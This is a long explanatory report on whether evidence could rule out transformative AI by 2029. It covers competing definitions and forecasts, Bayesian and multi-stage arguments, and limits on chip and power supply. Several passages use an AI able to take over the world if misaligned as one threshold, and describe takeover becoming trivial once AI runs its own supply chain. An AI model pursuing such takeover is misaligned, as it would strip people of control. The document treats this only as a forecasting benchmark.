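# What evidence could rule out transformative AI arriving within the next few years

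## What would have to be ruled out

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings on a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles a human mind. Holden Karnofsky defined the term this way in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), while he was setting priorities for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that older terms, such as "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work), direct most of the concern towards human-like or very general systems. Karnofsky's term could also cover an AI that sped up a few important sciences and was useless at everything else.

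Informed people disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) compares two forecasts. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, put his median date for the full automation of remote work at 2045. Accepting Erdil's median would not rule out arrival before 2030. That would require evidence against the early dates in particular, and whether such evidence exists depends a good deal on how transformative AI is defined.

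### Transformative by which measure

Karnofsky admitted that his short definition left much to judgment, so he added a longer one. AI counts as transformative if it could do all the work of human scientists, without human help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It also counts if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people. AI-based surveillance or weapons count if they themselves become the main driver of the transition. Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress how extreme the intended scale is, because people who talk of "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution" often mean something smaller.

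Forecasters who want a measurable threshold for transformative AI often use economic growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives a tenfold acceleration in growth as a common definition. The world economy grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years; at 30% it would double in under three. For growth like that to appear before 2030, businesses would need to be using AI across much of the economy by 2028 or 2029. This makes growth the most demanding of the usual measures, and transformative AI defined this way the easiest to argue against.

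Ord looks for the point after which existing plans stop making sense. He offers three examples: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (had goals its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. There is no reason to expect these in the same year. Half of humanity cannot become unemployable until employers have actually replaced people, so the date of that change includes every delay between building a working system and using it. Karnofsky's clause about most jobs requires only that AI be "capable of performing" them, which a system meets on the day it exists. The two conditions cover about the same share of jobs but could be met many years apart. The rate of technological progress might double somewhere in between, since researchers can adopt a new system long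 before factories and hospitals do, though there is no agreed way to measure that rate.

Unlike the other measures, takeover concerns what a system could do, so the condition could be met inside a single company while every economic statistic looked normal. Ord told Rob Wiblin (2026), in an interview recorded in July, that he couldn't really rule out that this had already happened in secret, though he thought it unlikely. Even this measure has an early reading, when takeover becomes possible, and a late one, when it becomes trivial. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argues in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that takeover would be trivial once AI could run its whole supply chain of chip factories, power plants and machinery better without people than with them. It is harder to say how much sooner takeover would become possible.

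Sarma and colleagues deal with much of this by distinguishing when a capability first exists, when companies deploy it widely, and when society measurably changes. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can then both be right.

Wording alone can also change a forecast a lot. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. For "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation, it was 2116. The survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, in both cases, although Sarma and colleagues take the later date to include economic deployment as well as capability. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes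 from the wording.

The gaps are smaller when one careful forecaster compares several milestones, but they still matter over a period this short. Ryan Greenblatt made such a comparison in spring 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering). According to a summary, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, he gave a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI company would lose less by dismissing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. He gave 17% for the same kind of parity across the whole AI supply chain and in conflict. His medians for the two were early 2031 and late 2034. Cotra's rule of thumb implies larger gaps. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

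A sound argument against transformative AI by one measure may not rule it out by another. For example, growth figures for 2029 could be ordinary even if an AI able to take over existed.

### A late median and an early tail

The period at issue, "the next few years", runs from December 2026 to the end of 2029, a little over three years.

People usually summarize their expectations with a median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. To rule out an early arrival, they need a lower bound, a date before which arrival has only a small stated probability, such as 5% or 1%. Neither number determines the other. For example, someone who believes that transformative AI requires a factory that cannot open before 2031 might have a median of 2032, which is early by most standards, and still put the probability of arrival by 2029 close to zero.

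Ord is in the opposite position. He forecasts AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is also doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. In March 2026 he put his median at 2038 and his 80% interval at 3 to 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance of arrival before about March 2029 and a 10% chance of arrival after about 2126. He also gave about a 20% chance of arrival within five years, by early 2031. His probability of arrival by the end of 2029 must therefore be between 10% and 20%, and interpolating linearly gives roughly 14%.

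That is a one in seven chance, even though his median is twelve years away. To call 2030 a lower bound at the 5% level, he would need evidence that cut this probability by nearly two thirds. At the 1% level, the evidence would have to cut it by more than nine tenths.

The distribution's lopsided shape makes this possible. Ord's 10% date is nine years before his median, and his 90% date is 88 years after it. He bases his planning advice on the breadth of the distribution, and he objects to quoting any single number from it because almost everyone hears "four years" as "between three and five". In the July interview he kept his median at 2038 but also said that he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

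In 2016, Karnofsky gave lower bounds on the probability of transformative AI within 20 years rather than a median estimate of when it would arrive. He put the probability at 10% or more, and said he was highly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. These bounds were enough for him to decide whether the risk deserved funding. Anyone who wants to rule out an early arrival has to overturn claims of this kind.

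### How people measure progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second for 100 days, perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. If better methods cut that requirement to a third in a year, a developer could then match a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations using 3 × 10²⁵.

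Effective compute combines training compute and software efficiency. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, multiplies the two, so a laboratory that uses four times the compute with methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. But efficiency has to be defined relative to a given level of ability, so effective compute depends on a separate measure of ability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group, acknowledges this and calls the idea that training compute is a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

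Time horizon is one such measure of ability. METR gives models a large set of tasks, rates each task by how long it takes people, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The model may finish those tasks in minutes, and the figure does not mean that it can work unsupervised for five hours on any task. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored nearly five hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that a year later the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had reached about a work week, and that the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

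The two results come from somewhat different tests. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), introduced new tasks. Some are more open-ended, and some would take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The human times for those long tasks are estimates.

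The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many standard tests into one score, so that models from different years can be compared even when the older tests have become too easy. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the current score at 161, rising by 15 points a year. At that pace, the best model of August 2027 would score about 176. The points have no natural unit, and the AI Futures Project treats them as a logarithmic scale of effective compute, on which every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. METR relied on an index of this kind in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because measuring acceleration requires such a scale.

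### Three milestones that people swap

A superhuman AI researcher is AI so good at AI research that a laboratory would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compare it with a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. It has to write code and have what they call research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. It does not need skills unrelated to AI research, such as running a hospital or winning a lawsuit.

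Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, and we can't tell whether those effects have occurred from a list of the AI's abilities.

Each step from one to the next needs its own argument. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, a superhuman AI researcher is followed by anything from superintelligence within months to a feedback loop that fizzles out until more compute arrives. The group describes the way it translates research ability into general ability as very rough. Ord also doubts the last step. He compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job, but whom nobody would choose to run Apple.

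The order of these milestones isn't fixed either. Karnofsky explicitly allowed for AI that transforms the world through a few domains, without general mastery. Proof that top-expert-dominating AI could not exist before 2030 would therefore not rule out transformative AI, unless one also showed that narrower systems could not transform the world. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would make transformative AI by 2029 considerably more likely but would not guarantee it.

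Even careful writers can conflate AI that matches top experts with transformative AI. Ord reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, of when AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A few paragraphs later, he reads the same curve as a 28% chance of *transformative* AI within the current US presidential term. That reading is right only if transformative AI follows expert-level AI almost immediately, which his own comparison with the graduate gives reason to doubt.

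### What AI can do in December 2026

Impressions of AI go out of date within months. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how Cotra published forecasts for the year in January 2026, and by early March her figure for the time horizon on software tasks already looked too low. By August, when AI was proving dozens of specialised theorems, she was also reconsidering her prediction that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal, which she found harder to judge. AI has disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry, by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. The best models complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a week. They do worse on tasks that can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful; models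 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports.

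## How evidence can make an early arrival improbable

METR's staff judged none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and a sceptic could use that result to argue against transformative AI arriving by the end of 2029. One option is a necessary-condition argument, that AI can't transform the world until it does open-ended research well and can't learn to do so by then. The sceptic could also treat good research judgment as a leading indicator that would probably appear some time before transformative AI, and take its absence as a sign that arrival isn't close. A third option is to measure how fast models have improved at such work and extrapolate the trend past 2030. Only the necessary-condition argument could reduce the probability to zero, but the others can lower it by an amount given by Bayes' rule.

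### How far one observation moves a probability

The rule is simplest with odds. A probability of 30% is the same as odds of 3 to 7, or 3/7.

odds after an observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2029 than if it doesn't.

Someone might start with a 30% probability that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2029, about twice what Ord's forecast implies. If an indicator then fails to appear, and it would be absent in 20% of the worlds where transformative AI arrives by that date and in 70% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 20/70, or 2/7. The odds fall from 3/7 to 6/49, a probability of about 11%.

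Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 possible futures, 300 have an early arrival, and 60 of those lack the indicator. Of the 700 without an early arrival, 490 lack it. That leaves 550 futures without the indicator, and 60 of them, or 11%, have an early arrival. The indicator appears in the other 450 futures, and 240 of those, or 53%, have an early arrival. A sceptic who plans to cite the indicator's absence should therefore be ready to raise their estimate from 30% to 53% if it appears.

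Lowering the probability of an early arrival from 30% to 1% takes much stronger evidence, because the odds have to fall from 3/7 to 1/99. The evidence has to favour a later arrival by about 42 to 1. Reaching 5% takes about 8 to 1. Starting from Ord's roughly 14%, the ratios are about 16 to 1 for reaching 1% and 3 to 1 for reaching 5%.

Few indicators are dependable enough for the absence of just one to provide 42 to 1 evidence against early arrival. The indicator would have to be absent in no more than 2.4% of the worlds where transformative AI arrives early, even if it were certain to be absent in all other worlds.

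### Why correlated evidence adds less

The missing indicator in the example favours a later arrival by 3.5 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for three such indicators gives 43 to 1, which is just enough to lower the probability of an early arrival from 30% to 1%. The multiplication is valid only if the indicators are independent of one another both in worlds where transformative AI arrives early and in worlds where it arrives later.

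Suppose the first indicator is a jump in economic growth and the second is a jump in productivity, or output per hour worked. If businesses are slow to adopt a powerful system, neither jump will appear. The likelihood ratio for the second indicator therefore has to be calculated only from worlds where growth is ordinary. Say productivity is also ordinary in 80% of those worlds with early arrival and 90% of those without it. Ordinary productivity then favours a later arrival by only 9 to 8, and lowers the probability of early arrival from 10.9% to 9.8%. Treating the two indicators as independent would have lowered it to 3.4%.

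A hundred economic statistics might be little stronger as evidence against an early arrival than one, because they have so much in common. A limit on chip production and a weakness in AI systems' research judgment have less in common, so together they could be much stronger evidence than two measures of economic output.

### How the three arguments go wrong

A necessary-condition argument is logically valid, so the only doubt is about its premises. Someone who is 90% sure that X is necessary for transformative AI and, independently, 90% sure that X can't exist before 2030 should be 81% sure that both premises are true. If they would put early arrival at 30% should either premise be false, their overall estimate is 19% of 30%, or nearly 6%. To get down to 1%, they would need to be about 97% sure that both premises are true.

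People most often go wrong in judging what transformative AI requires. They may mistake one route for the only route, or treat the required amount of something as fixed when better methods keep reducing it. The requirements also depend on how transformative AI is defined. Cheap robots may be necessary for AI that does nearly all jobs, but they aren't obviously necessary for AI that doubles the rate of technological progress.

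In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) considered the well-known objection that if AI were about to cause explosive economic growth, growth should already be speeding up, but it was stagnating in the most developed economies. He called this a reasonable perspective and said that it made him especially sceptical of transformative AI arriving by 2036. He still gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology would arrive by that year.

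The growth objection is only as strong as the link between AI's abilities and national statistics in the years before arrival, and there is some reason to think that link is loose. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) recalls how strange it was that daily life kept going after computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person. People had talked about that milestone for decades. If ordinary life can continue after such a milestone, the fact that it continues now is weak evidence against the next one coming soon.

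Even an infallible indicator can rule out arrival only as far ahead as its lead time. Suppose one always appears exactly two years before transformative AI. If it is missing in December 2026, that rules out arrival before December 2028, but not in 2029. If the original 30% consisted of 5% for 2027, 10% for 2028 and 15% for 2029, removing the first two years (and ignoring the last few weeks of 2028) leaves a probability of 15/85, or about 18%, for 2029. The sceptic would have to wait another year for the same indicator to rule out 2029 as well.

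Extrapolations of economic growth depend on which trend is extended. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, and extending that trend never produces explosive growth. Over all of economic history, however, growth has mostly accelerated. Karnofsky cites an Open Philanthropy analysis that extended this longer trend and got explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, though he warned against putting much weight on this as a forecast. Neither trend gives explosive growth before 2030, but these are central projections, which don't set a lower bound on when it could happen.

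Recent AI trends move so fast that small changes in slope greatly change the forecast. If the time horizon on software tasks is now one 40-hour week and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, it will reach about 25 working years by the end of 2029. If the doubling time lengthens to a year, it will reach only about two working months by then. Nobody knows how long a horizon transformative AI requires, so even knowing the slope would not be enough to predict when it will arrive.

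### Who has to prove what

All these calculations started from a 30% probability of early arrival. Someone who starts at 1% already considers it improbable without further evidence, so much of the disagreement is about the starting probability.

Karnofsky thought the common reaction that forecasts of transformative AI are too wild to take seriously usually came from some simple, relevant way of looking at the question that made the forecast look very unlikely. For example, humanity's past and future may span 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, which suggests a starting probability of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 that this century is the most important. Karnofsky put the chance that it is, in some sense, at 15–30%. He answered that this century is visibly unusual, because the economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history and because we live very close to the first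 attempts to build AI.

The history of those attempts gives a more useful prior for 2029. Open Philanthropy's report on semi-informative priors estimated the probability of AGI using only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they had so far failed. Its best guess, as of 2021, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, rising to 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky said his own probabilities were higher, but not by much, and concluded that the burden of proof was not enormous.

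The method extends the old puzzle of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if you know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. In the simplest solution, the chance of at least one success in the next m tries after N failures is m/(N + m + 1). If each year since 1956 counts as one failed try at developing transformative AI, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of success in the next three years is 3/74, or about 4%.

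But years may be the wrong unit for counting tries. If a try is a fixed amount of computing, and laboratories use as much of it in the next three years as in all of history so far, the same formula gives a probability of nearly one half that one will succeed in that time. This estimate is too crude to use as a forecast, but it shows that 70 years of failed attempts are weak evidence against an early arrival when effort is growing quickly, and can't by themselves justify a probability as low as 1%.

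Karnofsky also considered the complaint that technologists have always said AI was just around the corner. An Open Philanthropy review of past forecasts found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later accounts often exaggerate it. The boom of the early 1980s seems to have focused on narrow, commercially useful programs. Karnofsky saw little reason in this record to demand extraordinary proof for careful estimates.

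### Ten steps to less than 1%

The most complete argument from necessary conditions is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. They used a demanding definition from Open Philanthropy, roughly that AI can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that had to go right by 2043, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

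| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry massively expands production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
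| Regulation does not derail the process | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The resulting probability of arrival by 2043 is 0.4%. If that estimate is right, the probability of arrival by the end of 2029 can be no higher, which is more than low enough to rule it out under this definition, but not under the others. Sanders said they would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as humans, or for AI that raised world output by more than 100%.

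None of the ten steps is close to impossible. If each had a 58% probability, the product would be about the same, roughly 0.4%, and at 79% each it would be nearly 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that reaching 10% required unreasonably high probabilities for the individual steps.

Their reasoning about learning speed explains their middling figure. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, could practise very quickly because a computer can simulate the game and score the result. Self-driving cars learn more slowly because simulations of roads are imperfect, and companies need fleets and human supervisors to find out whether a manoeuvre was safe. The slow part is the cycle of deploying a system, collecting data, training on it and deploying again, rather than the final training run, as Sanders said in the forum discussion.

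### The objection to long chains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, had described the general problem years earlier in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

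Yudkowsky thinks people who reason like this fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the time the early stages had succeeded. He thinks they also overlook other routes to the same outcome and give middling probabilities to every stage, so a long enough list makes any event look improbable. *Multiple stage fallacy*, another essay on the same example, is less critical of the original 2% estimate. It says the likely mistake was to claim that Trump, having passed four stages, would still have at best an even chance at each of the others.

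A small model shows the size of the effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that building AGI is easy, in which case each of five technical steps has a 90% chance of success. Otherwise each has a 40% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the five together as if they were independent gives 3%. The true probability of passing all five is about 13%. After four successes, AGI is probably easy to build, and the chance of passing the fifth step has risen from 50% to 83%. Raising the estimate for that step to 70% would seem generous but would still be too low.

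Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discussed this problem in their paper and replied to critics that their numbers were already conditional. For example, the 46% for chips and power assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and it would have been much lower without that assumption. This is a fair answer to the charge that they simply multiplied unconditional guesses, but outsiders can't easily check whether they adjusted far enough.

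Careful conditioning doesn't answer a different criticism, that several of the steps aren't required. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five independent, normally distributed numbers is above its average, and getting 1 in 32 by requiring each number to be above its own average. The right answer is 1 in 2, since a high number can make up for a low one. Conditioning wouldn't fix the error, because 1 in 32 is already the correct probability that all five numbers are above average. AI development has similar trade-offs. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and a more capable AI can do useful work with a worse robot. AI that was good at research might also improve the chips, the robots and its own training, even if it had learned no physical skills at first.

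Sanders thought the biggest disagreement was over how fast AI would improve itself. He acknowledged that if that rate were high, their conditional probabilities would look too low and too independent. This matters even more for 2029 than for 2043, because if all the technical steps succeed within three years, something almost certainly accelerated them together.

The derailment steps led to a similar dispute. A critic pointed out that if the five technical steps had only a 1% chance of being finished by 2043, then if they were finished by then, it would probably be just before the deadline. That would leave little time for anything to go wrong afterwards, so a 62% chance of derailment looked too high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they meant disasters that delay AGI while people are still building it. If AGI would otherwise be finished in 2042, a bad enough war at any time in the previous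 two decades could make it miss the deadline. That seems right, but it also means that derailment would be much less likely if AGI turned out to be easy to build.

Breaking a forecast into steps can still be reasonable. Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the practice after Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman wrote that he had used conditional probabilities and saw no serious alternative route that he had left out. Businesses estimate sales in the same way, from the share of customers who get through each step of a purchase, and do much better than by guessing the total. Kaufman conceded that it is really hard to imagine having fully absorbed several surprises in a row, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. Businesses can also measure each step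 on thousands of customers, an advantage that forecasts of AGI lack.

### What has happened to the steps since 2023

The algorithms step has been tested most directly. In 2023 Sanders thought it clear that the algorithms for AGI did not yet exist. Models have since completed a week's software work and disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, as one would expect if the step were going well. These results don't complete the step, which requires algorithms that can learn nearly any human task. Whether the step has been met is also hard to judge without a stated limit on training computation. In the same 2023 discussion, one commenter gave about an 80% chance of success to a plan for reaching AGI with that year's algorithms and 10⁵⁰ training operations, far more than anyone could perform.

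The evidence on learning speed fits the paper's account of what makes learning slow fairly well. AI has advanced fastest in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and remains weak where checking takes human judgment. But this also means that AI has learned quickly in the fields most useful for AI research, which is the route to an early arrival that the paper's critics had in mind.

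The $25 step lowers the product most, and it rests partly on an estimate of how much computing the brain does. Critics objected in 2023 that, by the same estimate, matching human vision should take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, although programs already matched people on a range of visual tasks. At $25 an hour, a week of human work costs $1,000, which anyone can now compare with the price of running an AI on the software tasks where models succeed. That comparison would leave out most physical jobs. Progress in software also does little to test the robot step, and the chip step depends on how fast factories and power plants can expand.

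No war, pandemic, depression or law has stopped AI development since the paper appeared. This should raise the paper's estimate only slightly. If the derailment risks were spread evenly over 20 years, getting through the first three and a half years would raise the chance of avoiding them all from 38% to about 45%, and the overall estimate from 0.4% to just under 0.5%.

The larger uncertainty is whether the ten-step model is right. Someone who is 90% sure of it, but would put the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 at 30% if the model is wrong, would still have an overall estimate of about 3%. Adding an eleventh step would lower the model's estimate but also add another premise to doubt. A stronger argument would rest on a single condition that is clearly necessary and takes years to meet for physical reasons. The most promising candidate is the supply of chips.

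## How much computing power can exist by 2030

TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, makes almost all the chips that train and run advanced AI, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. TSMC's output over the next three years depends mostly on factories it has already built or begun. If transformative AI needs more computing power than those factories can supply by the end of 2029, it can't arrive by then.

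### From factory to data centre

An AI chip starts as a silicon wafer in a fabrication plant, or fab. Machines from the Dutch company ASML print the circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A packaging line then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Server makers build the packaged chips into racks, and cloud companies install the racks in data centres. The largest data centres draw about a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes.

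Fabs take the longest to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the time to build a new cutting-edge fab at four to five years, because construction takes about three years and permits can add more. Upgrading an existing fab takes about two years, including a 12-to-18-month wait for ASML's machines. Very large data centres also need a lot of power, and a new power plant takes two to three years even when built quickly, though past American plants have taken up to six years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 2.1 years for a gigawatt data centre.

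| Project | Time it takes | Latest start to finish by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| New cutting-edge fab | 4–5 years | End of 2025 |
| Major upgrade of an existing fab | About 2 years | End of 2027 |
| Very large power plant | 2–3 years | End of 2027 |
| Gigawatt data centre | 2.1 years | Late 2027 |
| Purchase of tens of thousands of chips | About half a year | Mid-2029 |

A fab not yet under construction will therefore almost certainly add no computing power before 2030. The other dates are generous, since a fab has to finish its upgrade well before its chips can reach a data centre.

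Chip designers can't easily switch from TSMC to another manufacturer. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) reports that Samsung and Intel are behind TSMC in 3-nanometre manufacturing, and that designers fix most chip designs one to three years ahead. TSMC is hurrying to build more 3-nanometre factories, and TrendForce expects the world's 3-nanometre capacity to exceed that of the previous generation by the end of 2026.

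The scarcest part of the AI chip supply chain changes from year to year. In 2025 it was memory and packaging. AI chips used a fairly small share of the most advanced wafers, so their designers could get more wafers by outbidding other customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Getting more is becoming harder as Nvidia's new Rubin chips move to the 3-nanometre process, where they compete with phone and PC processors for capacity. The think tank CNAS (2026) quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying that the bottleneck is TSMC's wafers, not electricity. Chipmakers are also slow to expand because fabs are expensive and the industry has overbuilt before.

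EUV machines may be the tightest limit by the end of the decade. The best available figures are second-hand, from *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel. The notes put ASML's output at about 70 machines a year, rising to about 100 by 2030, when the world would have around 700. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt of AI chips, 700 machines would allow at most 200 gigawatts. That figure is best read as gigawatts added per year, since the machines keep working for years, and it assumes that they make only AI chips.

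### How predictable supply has been

In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI counts computing power in H100 equivalents. The H100, Nvidia's most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second at its peak. A chip with 2.3 times that peak speed counts as 2.3 H100s, though real performance also depends on memory and on the connections between chips.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, part of AI 2027, put the world's stock of AI compute at 10 million H100 equivalents and forecast growth of 2.25 times a year, to 100 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, which is close to the forecast's path. If current sales trends continue, the total will reach nearly 140 million by the end of 2027, and the forecast will have been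 less than 30% too low after almost three years. That would be good by the standards of this field, where even Epoch's estimates of past sales are often uncertain by a factor of two.

Individual projects are harder to predict. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years would have been normal. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to open in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest site. Companies can speed up the construction of a data centre much more easily than that of a fab, so the maximum supply of computing power depends mainly on wafers.

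Lead times also set a minimum for supply, because chips last for several years and companies that have paid for fabs and data centres want to use them. This minimum is less firm than the maximum, since investors can cancel orders faster than anyone can build a fab. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Any spending above their cash flow has to come from savings, lenders or shareholders.

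### The chips of 2029

The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100 equivalents, of which about 13 million were new that year. Quarterly sales of computing power have since grown 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive. If 2.5-fold growth continues through 2026, that year's sales will add 33 million H100 equivalents, for a total of about 53 million.

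The table continues from there under different assumptions. Computing power per dollar has been improving by 49% a year, so the amount of computing power sold each year can grow even if spending doesn't.

| What happens to sales of new computing power | Sold in 2029 | Total by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| They keep growing 2.5 times a year | 520 million | 870 million |
| The same until 2027, then spending stays flat | 185 million | 450 million |
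| Spending stays flat from 2026 | 110 million | 290 million |
| Sales stop growing after 2026 | 33 million | 150 million |

The top row looks barely possible. Total spending on AI chips and data centres, now approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output, would have to reach nearly $5 trillion by 2029. The chips sold that year would draw between 165 and 210 gigawatts, based on chip efficiency estimates in Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026). Making them would take nearly every EUV machine in the world. Even in the bottom row, which assumes that the industry stops growing within weeks, the stock of computing power almost triples in three years.

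The second row, 450 million, is a reasonable middle case, but one developer would have only part of that. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, or 10% to 15% of those in operation worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the rest of the industry, so one of them might have a quarter of the total by 2029. Developers also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. Nesov assumes that a leading company uses around 30% of its computing power for its largest pretraining run (the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict data), and that the run lasts three months at 40% of peak speed.

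450 million × 25% × 30% ≈ 34 million H100 equivalents

34 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 40% × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ operations

The largest training run Epoch AI has documented is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov thinks the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. The run in the calculation would be 400 times as large as Grok 4's and about 150 times as large as his figure for 2026. The other rows of the table give between 7 × 10²⁸ and 4 × 10²⁹ operations.

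Nesov himself expects 2 × 10²⁸ operations for a model of 2028, 8 × 10²⁸ for 2029 and 10²⁹ for 2030. He is more cautious partly because he expects a leading company to have 28 gigawatts at the end of 2029, whereas the middle case implies about 45. Location also matters, because a run on 34 million H100 equivalents would draw around 13 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* found plans for single campuses of only one to five. It estimated that a network of American sites might supply 2 to 45 gigawatts if the connections between them were fast enough. A company that had to train in one place, with five gigawatts, would be limited to about 8 × 10²⁸ operations.

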